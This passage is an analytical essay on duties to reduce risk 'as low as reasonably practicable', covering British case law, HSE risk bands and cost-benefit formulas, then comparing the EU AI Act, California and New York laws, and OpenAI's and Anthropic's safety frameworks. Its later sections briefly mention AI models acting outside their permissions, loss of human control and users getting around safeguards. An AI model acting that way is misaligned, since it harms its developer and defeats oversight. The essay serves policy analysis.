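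The Court of Appeal accepted that cost could count but ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must also make this comparison before the accident.

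According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a case summary from a British legal-advice organisation, the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this road was reasonably practicable. The court found that an owner who had not weighed the risk against the cost could not use the excuse that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. It made no finding that the timber was worth its price.

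The three judges also disagreed about which costs and risks to compare. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died, which made the timber cheap. Asquith thought the comparison might cover all the Board's mines, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would turn up. That would make the cost enormous, but the comparison would also have to count the reduced risk to every miner the timber would protect. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at the particular road but would have considered a wider argument. The Board had taken over the nation's mines less than a year before the accident, and Tucker suggested that it could have shown a plan for securing all the roads, starting with some areas, but it had offered none.

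### Who has to prove it

Edwards was a claim for compensation, but the employer also bears the burden of proof in criminal cases, under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974). The section applies the same rule to duties to do what is "practicable" and to use the "best practicable means".

In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He argued that defendants would already have considered what they could practicably do to protect people, because their duty required it. An employer that has done this work has the evidence in its files. The burden is a problem for employers that have not done it, as it was for the Coal Board.

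Courts later disagreed about whether the rule was fair to defendants. The Court of Appeal upheld it in Davies v Health and Safety Executive in December 2002, and the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* describes that decision as apparently settling the conflict. An employer therefore fails to prove its defence if the evidence on cost and risk is evenly balanced.

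### From good practice to the last measure

Most employers don't need to calculate anything, because they start with good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when an employer applies them properly to a relevant case. These standards can come from official codes, HSE guidance, standards bodies such as BSI, or trade associations. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well established across an industry.

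Approved codes carry the most weight. If a prosecutor proves that an employer ignored a relevant approved code, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in another way. Employers may also depart from other kinds of good practice, but HSE will want assurance that the risk is no greater.

Good practice can be less strict than best practice. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a stricter control merely because a few companies have adopted it, and a company that has exceeded the accepted standard may return to it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, adds in its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that good practice has no legal basis of its own. It is a regulator's policy, which is likely to persuade a court but does not bind it.

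The analysis can often end there for an ordinary workshop, but not for a new technology with no settled practice, or for a plant that could kill many people at once in a way existing standards do not cover. In those cases, the duty holder has to list what else it could do. ONR reduces the task to two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why shouldn't it do so?

The list should begin with the safest option and include partial measures and combinations. Removing a hazard ranks above reducing it, which ranks above controlling it, and engineered protection ranks above written procedures. Starting with the safest design means a company has to give a reason for each step down from it. If the company instead starts with its existing plant and looks for small additions, it can easily miss a better design.

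The next step is to estimate what each measure would achieve and what it would cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major industrial hazards, gives several rules for this. If a measure saves the company money, for example by reducing damage to equipment, the company must subtract the saving from the cost. If the measure moves risk to someone else, the added risk reduces the benefit. For instance, storing a chemical in drums instead of one large tank may protect the neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums.

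Costs must also be realistic. An operator may count the profit it loses while a power station is shut down to install a safeguard. But if the station was going to shut down anyway, ONR allows the operator to count only the profit lost on the extra days.

Finally, the duty holder must adopt every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, not only the one with the best return. HSE will not accept a significantly cheaper option that protects people less if the more protective one is reasonably practicable.

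### Three bands of risk

The procedure so far sets no upper limit on risk. If every further measure were ruinously expensive, a company could show that it had reduced a severe risk as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE therefore also considers how large the remaining risk is.

HSE began to publish limits because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, recommended it. Layfield wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, and thought the public had too little information to understand how the regulator judged safety. The limits now appear in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which divides risks into three bands.

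| Band | Yearly risk of death, worker | Yearly risk of death, member of the public | What HSE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, unless the risk comes down or there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Expects the duty holder to keep the risk ALARP and review it |
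| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The boundary between the top two bands is the tolerability limit. A worker who spent forty years at that limit would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from the job. Few British workers come near it. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite", partly because they are based on the activities that are hardest to control. It calls them guidelines for people to interpret with common sense.

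HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It would treat the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to a group of industrial installations. Ministers decided that the risk there was just tolerable after improvements, and HSE used that level as a benchmark. The limit reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as dam failures or crushes in sports stadiums.

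The bands do not replace the duty. ONR points out that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable, because no proportionate measure would reduce it enough. A risk can also be broadly acceptable while its owner is breaking the law by leaving out a cheap safeguard, though the regulator will probably prioritize other risks.

### The formula and its two numbers

Where common sense does not settle the comparison, the duty holder can put both sides into money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that circulated among pipeline operators, gives the rule as a formula. In a slightly rearranged form, a duty holder may refuse a measure only if

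cost > disproportion factor × benefit

The benefit is the monetary value of the harm that the measure should avert. For deaths, that is the reduction in each person's yearly risk, multiplied by the number of people, the number of years and the value of preventing one death. The duty holder may reject the measure only if its cost exceeds the benefit multiplied by a disproportion factor. A factor of 1 would make this an ordinary cost-benefit test, and any higher factor gives more weight to safety.

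The value of preventing a death is an average used for planning, not the price of a particular person's life. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts it at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. Employers bear £111,200 of the financial costs, about 5 percent of the full £2,264,000. An employer that counted only its own losses would therefore turn down most of the measures the law requires.

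The disproportion factor is much less certain. At the Sizewell B inquiry, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. ONR still gives these figures in its 2025 guide. The note for inspectors of major hazards uses a similar scale, from at least 1 or 2 near the broadly acceptable band to at least 10 at the tolerability limit. Between those points, HSE leaves the factor to professional judgment. According to slides for a meeting of pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006), the factor is "rarely" above about 30.

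### A guard for twenty workers

Suppose twenty workers use a machine, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by it, which is well inside the tolerable band. A guard would halve the risk and last for 25 years.

Without the guard, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.00005, or 0.001 a year. The guard halves that, preventing 0.0005 deaths a year, or 0.0125 over 25 years. At a rounded value of £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £25,000. With a factor of 3, the employer must spend up to £75,000, so it must fit a guard that costs £60,000 but may refuse one that costs £200,000.

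Inspectors do the same calculation in a different order. A £60,000 guard that prevents 0.0125 deaths costs £4.8 million per death prevented, 2.4 times the official value. The £200,000 guard costs £16 million per death prevented, 8 times that value.

These verdicts look firm, but several of the inputs could reasonably have been different. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Benefit | Most the employer must pay | £60,000 guard | £200,000 guard |
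|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £25,000 | £75,000 | Must fit | May refuse |
| HSE's 2026 value, £2,264,000 per death | £28,300 | £84,900 | Must fit | May refuse |
| An older value of £1 million per death | £12,500 | £37,500 | May refuse | May refuse |
| Future benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | £20,700 | £62,200 | Must fit | May refuse |
| Future benefits discounted at 3.5% a year | £16,500 | £49,400 | May refuse | May refuse |
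| The guard also prevents one serious injury in 25 years | £70,600 | £211,800 | Must fit | Must fit |
| A factor of 10 | £25,000 | £250,000 | Must fit | Must fit |

HSE's note on major hazards still gives the older value of about £1 million, so an employer could easily use it by mistake. That employer would then wrongly reject the cheaper guard.

Discounting gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. The Treasury's standard rate is 3.5 percent a year, but HSE uses 1.5 percent for health and safety benefits, reasoning that people value safety more as they become richer. HSE applies both rates in its *Cost-benefits detailed analysis* of changes to accident reporting. In the example, an employer that discounted everything at 3.5 percent would avoid having to provide a guard that is required when safety benefits are discounted at 1.5 percent.

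The injury row changes the result the most. HSE values an average injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week at £45,600. If the guard prevents just one of these in 25 years, the total benefit nearly triples and the employer has to fit even the expensive version of the guard. A machine that can kill people usually injures far more people than it kills, so an analysis that counts only deaths will often be badly wrong.

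HSE therefore expects duty holders to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds (a sensitivity analysis), especially when they use the calculation to justify rejecting a measure. HSE also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for an ALARP decision.

### How far to trust the answer

HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what "gross" means, and that HSE has no algorithm of its own for deciding it. The usual factors are hard to derive from the judgment in Edwards. Asquith described gross disproportion as a risk that is "insignificant" beside the sacrifice, and a benefit of £25,000 is hardly insignificant beside a cost of £80,000. Read literally, Asquith's test might require a factor well above 3. But Asquith was not thinking about ratios, and Tucker said only that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

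There is a respectable argument against having any factor above 1. Spending £200,000 on the expensive guard prevents 0.0125 deaths. Spending it on measures whose cost equals their benefit would prevent 0.1 deaths, eight times as many. A society that wants to save the most lives with a fixed budget should therefore first buy the measures that cost least per death prevented, wherever they are.

But an employer that declines to fit a guard does not normally give the money to someone who would use it better. HSE also argues from fairness that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection. A pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to one person. A factor that rises with the risk directs more money to protecting the people in most danger. That seems a good reason for a factor above 1, but it does not help in choosing between 3 and 10.

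The calculation works even less well for rare catastrophes. An accident that would kill 50 people and is expected once in 5,000 years is exactly at HSE's limit. Its expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, valued at £20,000. Even if the operator had to spend up to 10 times that amount, it could refuse a measure that cost £300,000 a year and removed the danger completely. Yet if the accident were slightly more likely, HSE would call it intolerable. The calculation treats one disaster that kills 50 people as no worse than 50 separate deaths, but the public plainly considers it worse.

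The probability is also the number that analysts know least about. HSE accepts that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In this example, a tenfold error could put the most the operator must pay at £20,000 or £2 million a year. If the possible death toll is large enough, a guess about a tiny probability can affect the result more than all the measured quantities in the analysis.

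HSE responds by relying less on the calculation. Where serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out, it takes a precautionary approach and expects duty holders to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. For plants where an accident could have severe consequences, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable. This is sensible, but it means the formula is least useful for the hazards people fear most. Duty holders can also dispute whether a measure looks reasonable much more easily than they can dispute a number.

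The British duty ignores whether a company can pay for safeguards. Lord Justice Denning stated the principle in 1951, in a negligence case about a window cleaner who fell from a sill, when he said that employers who could not afford proper safeguards should not ask men to do the work. The House of Lords also found the employer liable, but on narrower grounds. Lord Reid doubted that ladders or safety belts were practicable for window cleaning in general, partly because ladders made the work slower and more expensive.

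Money can also affect the judgment in other ways. ONR accepts that having the means to carry out a measure, and the need to put some measures before others, can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble". This resembles the plan that Tucker invited the Coal Board to produce. And because lost profit counts as a cost, a highly profitable plant has a stronger case against shutting down for repairs than a struggling one, which is at least odd for a rule that ignores a company's poverty.

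Some critics would replace the value of a death altogether. Thomas (2019), an engineer at the University of Bristol, writes that the British figure has "lost credibility" and prefers the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that it would be reasonable to spend, based on economic and actuarial data. If the result is above 1, the default is not to spend the money. Thomas calls the method fully objective, which seems too strong. Data on lifespans and incomes can be objective, but using them to limit safety spending is a value judgment, and so is setting the threshold at 1.

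### Can anyone ever finish?

Many companies make the opposite complaint, that however much they reduce risk, a duty to minimize it requires them to do more. This complaint has gone furthest in American nuclear regulation, where the corresponding rule is "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the radiation dose that workers and the public may receive. Operators must also keep doses as far below those limits as is practical, taking account of technology and the cost of improvements.

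Much of the case for ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, so that reducing even a very small dose brings some benefit. Critics argue that the harm from very low doses is unproven, and that operators spend heavily to avoid doses smaller than those people receive from natural sources. Defenders answer that studies cannot rule out the harm either, and that the word "reasonably" already lets an operator stop when the cost becomes excessive.

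In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA and to consider adopting fixed limits. In January 2026 the Department of Energy, which sets radiation rules for its own laboratories and sites, decided to drop ALARA.

With a fixed limit, operators would know when they had finished. But the duty to minimize would become a duty of result, and an operator just below the limit could ignore a shield that cost almost nothing. Doubts about the linear model are a reason to assign a smaller benefit, perhaps even zero, to reducing low doses, but not to stop comparing costs and benefits for doses that everyone agrees are harmful.

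Under ALARP, at least, the calculation eventually stops requiring further measures, because each improvement leaves less harm for the next one to prevent. Once the employer in the example has fitted its guard, the remaining risk is another 0.0125 deaths over 25 years, worth £25,000. If deaths are the only harm, no further measure that costs more than £75,000 can pass the test with a factor of 3, even if it would make the machine completely safe.

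The complaint is stronger where the inputs keep changing. Safeguards get cheaper, and practices that were once unusual become good practice. A company also cannot be sure in advance which factor an inspector has in mind, so it may do more than the law requires to avoid an argument. The British government has heard this from the nuclear industry. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* recognises that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects, and proposes more open discussion between companies and regulators. The proposals in NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* include refining the guidance on gross disproportion and improving knowledge of the costs that ONR's decisions impose.

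HSE may provide more certainty, though probably not much. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and have had only minor updates, in 2003. It is also moving the three-band framework onto new web pages, but it does not intend to change the principles. Until HSE finishes, a company that wants to refuse a safeguard has to combine HSE's value for a death, updated in November 2026, with disproportion factors that a witness suggested at an inquiry in the 1980s.

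## Duties to minimize risk in AI laws and company policies

Courts have interpreted the British duty for more than seventy-five years, but they have had almost no chance to interpret the corresponding AI laws and company policies, which are only a few years old. A developer therefore has to work out from the wording whether cost counts, whether risk has a fixed limit, what must be compared, and who must prove what.

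### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The main duty to minimize risk in the European Union's AI Act is in Article 9, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or marks exams, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The legal research model would probably count as high-risk if its developer sold it to courts to help judges research the law, but not if the developer sold it to law firms.

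The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or market them under their own name, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Any remaining risk also had to be acceptable. The wording closely follows medical device law, but as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, the draft left out that law's definition of the phrase, which allows a device manufacturer to refuse a safeguard that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Without that definition, a literal reader could conclude that a provider had to add a safeguard even if it made the system much less useful.

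Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this test unworkable. AI risks are hard to predict and there is always one more measure to add, so a provider would never know when it had done enough or what compliance would cost. The draft also required providers to take account of the "state of the art". That might mean the most protective technology available or merely current good practice, and neither reading gives a principled reason to stop at that level. And if AI providers hid their cost analyses, as consultants had advised some device manufacturers to do, the law would be encouraging concealment even though it was meant to promote trustworthy AI.

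The last argument seems the strongest. A provider can't work out exactly when to stop reducing risk from the word "reasonable" either. But if it may lawfully consider cost, it can write down its reasons for stopping, and a regulator can then disagree with them.

Both bodies that had to agree on the law proposed changes. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to limit the duty to risks that a provider could "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The Parliament wanted to replace "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and to require that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". It also wanted providers to weigh safeguards against the system's benefits and, where relevant, to involve experts and outside stakeholders. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's version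 because it made providers justify where they drew the line.

The final text, adopted in 2024, takes something from each proposal. In the version on the AI Act Explorer website, providers must eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add suitable controls where appropriate. They must also give the organisations that use the system adequate information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The final text keeps the Council's limit but omits the Parliament's "reasonably" and its references to benefits and stakeholders.

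### Does cost count under Article 9?

Legal scholars disagree about what the change achieved. Some think it relaxed the duty, because the legislature removed the strict phrase and limited the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" risks and "appropriate and targeted" measures. On that view, a provider may weigh costs against benefits in the ordinary way and refuse any safeguard that costs more than the harm it would prevent. Supporters of this reading add that the Act also aims to promote innovation, and that a stricter rule would force providers to buy safeguards worth less than their price. The law professor Martin Ebers doubts part of this reading and has argued that the final text generally leaves no room for weighing a system's usefulness against its risks.

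In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann instead interprets the Act using ALARP. He compares the uses that the Act prohibits to the top band of the British framework, high-risk systems to the tolerable band, and minimal-risk systems to the broadly acceptable band. Under this interpretation, the provider of a high-risk system would have to keep reducing the risk until the next measure was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

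Article 9 of the AI Act does not mention gross disproportion, and the source that Teichmann cites for the test is a paper about investment risk. The risk bands also differ, since HSE's bands sort activities by the yearly chance of death, while the AI Act's sort systems mainly by what people use them for. A system that marks exams counts as high-risk even if it rarely makes mistakes.

Taken literally, the words suggest a stricter duty than either reading, because a safeguard can be technically feasible even if it is ruinously expensive. The US Supreme Court read "feasible" alone as "capable of being done", and adding "technically" seems to exclude cost even more clearly. However, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and that word probably allows cost to be considered.

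This would be an odd place to consider cost, because cost would help decide whether the duty covers a risk but not how far the provider has to reduce the risks it covers. A provider could even argue that Article 9 didn't cover a serious risk because there was no reasonable way to mitigate it, though a regulator would most want to see that kind of risk assessed.

Suppose the developer sells its model to courts, and the database check would cost £3 million a year and prevent £1 million of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the developer skip the check, but a literal reading of "technically feasible" would require it. Under ALARP, the answer would depend on whether a cost three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. Until the EU's Court of Justice settles which test applies, a developer can be confident it has done enough only if it adds the check.

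Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights, which are hard to put into a formula. HSE publishes a value for preventing a death, but there is no agreed value for preventing the unlawful rejection of a job applicant. Teichmann would judge such risks against legal standards, so a hiring system whose remaining bias caused systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable. That seems right, and it limits how far a cost-benefit reading of Article 9 can apply.

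### Who judges what is acceptable?

The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" leaves the judge unspecified. The provider makes the first judgment, and for most of the listed uses it also certifies its own compliance.

Providers will get some help from a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has officially recognised such a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. The draft standard for Article 9 is *AI Risk Management* (2026), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued in May. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so each provider would still choose its own. A provider would need a management policy for setting the criteria, a process for updating them and a file recording its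 work. The draft also has annexes on the evidence for the criteria and on interference with fundamental rights.

The draft may change. The public consultation in Germany ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN.

Article 9 makes the provider's choice a little harder to manipulate by requiring providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. The developer would have to commit to a threshold, perhaps one invented case in 10,000 answers, before measuring how often its model invents cases, so it could not simply declare the measured rate acceptable. The threshold must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which gives a regulator some basis for rejecting a very lenient one.

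Providers do not have to comply with any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force a few days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9 but narrowed its scope. Article 9 no longer applies directly to machinery. The omnibus also requires the Commission to specify where other product safety laws already protect people at least as well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply there.

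The rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives some providers a reason to release early and then change their systems as little as possible, which works against the duty to reduce risk continuously.

The omnibus also created a narrower duty, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The AI Act now prohibits companies from marketing systems designed to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to general image generators if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. A developer whose sensible filter still fails occasionally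 will have to argue that "reasonable and adequate", which describes an effort, governs over "reliably prevent", which describes a result.

### Acceptable systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to these models, but the rules do not state how far the mitigation must go. Much of the detail comes from a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

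The code's relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Every company that signs it must consider four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and explain why its use of those tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

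Before release, the company compares the model with its criteria and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it goes ahead, it sends a detailed justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The justification must include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is a good requirement because a developer that has listed those conditions will find it harder to ignore them.

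As under Article 9, the company sets the level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies have to define their criteria in advance and so cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. The code only partly supports this. A company can revise its framework later if it records what it changed and why, and it has to show the AI Office the new version within five business days. It could therefore loosen a tier after seeing a model's test results, although having to disclose the change to the regulator is a real deterrent.

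The code sets a more demanding benchmark than the draft standard. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and its signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least that level. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, the same phrase means what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". A safeguard that one leading laboratory has shown to work but nobody else has adopted could therefore be state of the art for a general-purpose model under the code but not for a high-risk system under the draft standard. A compliance team working with both texts could easily miss the difference.

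In another respect, the code is weaker than ALARP. A British employer must still fit a cheap guard even when the risk is already below the tolerability limit. The code's signatories commit to mitigations that make systemic risk acceptable, but it is unclear whether they must then add another safeguard, even one that costs almost nothing. The expectation of state-of-the-art measures may close part of this gap.

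A safety framework can also have all the expected headings without showing that the company keeps risk acceptably low, so readers still have to check what the company has written under them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the code and partly from Californian law, but said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". METR also cautioned that the template might not be fully compliant, so it doesn't prove that a company could satisfy the code on paper alone.

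### American laws require a published plan

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer assesses such risks, applies safeguards and, before deploying a model, reviews whether those safeguards are adequate. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

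The act does not require the developer to reduce that risk as far as possible, feasible or reasonable, and it sets no level the developer must reach. A developer that published a weak framework and followed it would comply with this part of the law. It would break the law if it departed from its framework or made materially false statements about the risk.

The rule still constrains developers somewhat, because it makes their voluntary promises legally binding. If a developer writes that outside experts will attack its safeguards before every major release, the law requires it to arrange that testing. Unfortunately, the rule also encourages vague drafting, because a developer that describes its safeguards more precisely has more ways of breaking the law.

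Legislators in California and New York had passed more demanding wording. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to the law California had enacted. Either original rule would have been a full duty to minimize risk, because a court would have had to decide how much risk a developer could reasonably leave in place. Under the versions that became law, courts will mostly check a developer's conduct against its own documents.

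### "Sufficiently minimize" at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a condition for releasing models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must meet this standard during development too.

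OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice in its accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Most of these requirements concern procedure. Staff first identify the plausible ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they select safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a threshold it must reach. For a malicious user, for example, they might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under determined attack, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

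The results go into a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

- the ways in which the harm could come about, each matched to its safeguards and security controls
- details of how effective the safeguards are
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of this information

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It weighs the model's capability, the harm that might follow, the evidence on the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a different form of release. It tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the risk. This is about the closest thing in the procedure to a mention of cost. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision,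 and a committee of the board oversees it.

The framework gives no figure for the risk that may remain. An appendix has examples of safeguards and tests, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet California's act and the European code, is not much more precise. Under it, OpenAI withholds a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". It gives no figure for either phrase, so a reader can only define each by the other. In practice, OpenAI treats a risk as sufficiently minimized when its advisers are confident that it is and its leaders agree.

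That is a weaker test than ALARP in one important way, because OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to be ready to justify leaving out further safeguards. ONR's inspectors ask what more a company could do and why it has not done it. OpenAI's required contents for a Safeguards Report do not include the safeguards that staff considered and rejected, or their reasons, though the advisers may well ask about them.

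OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026. When it published the governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was about to release.

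The April 2025 text contained no detailed plan for this. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, it was required to "halt further development". So for the most dangerous models, the text did not define "sufficiently minimize" beyond this requirement to halt.

### What if a rival has weaker safeguards?

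Safeguards on one company's model may achieve little if another company offers the same dangerous capability without them. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose, and several companies have written clauses about it.

OpenAI's clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or developed a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

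There is a sound argument for this. If a would-be attacker whom OpenAI refuses to help can get the same help elsewhere within minutes, the safeguard prevents less harm, and there is less reason to adopt a burdensome one.

The argument works only for harms where the user can switch to another model, not for a model's own failures. If a rival's model invents twice as many legal cases, lawyers who rely on the first developer's model are no safer. Nor does a rival's worse model reduce the harm from a model that acts outside its permissions on its developer's own computers. OpenAI's framework distinguishes malicious users from misaligned models, which cause harm by themselves, when it discusses safeguards. Its clause on rivals probably should make the same distinction but doesn't.

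Small increases can also add up. Suppose a careless company's release creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Five other developers then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk. Each could plausibly claim that its own increase was not meaningful, but together they have raised the risk by a quarter, to 2.5 percent. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival slows this weakening of safeguards but does not prevent it, because every developer could adopt safeguards only slightly better than the worst company's.

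Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards. The framework does not specify how much weight this risk gets or require OpenAI to disclose when it changes the outcome. A reader of a Safeguards Report would want to know whether the safeguards were sufficient in themselves or only in comparison with rivals' models. OpenAI judges whether a model has a dangerous biological or chemical capability against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot make the model seem less dangerous on that test.

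Anthropic has gone further in allowing for competition in its policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a condition much like OpenAI's: Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A footnote allowed it to lower the safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more ambitious and match safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic itself commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

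Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, though it judges for itself whether it leads. This policy is more candid than a strict promise that the company expects to break under pressure, a point similar to the one Fraser and Bello y Villarino made against "as far as possible". But much of the policy now works like California's act, as a duty to explain the risk more than to reduce it to a stated level.

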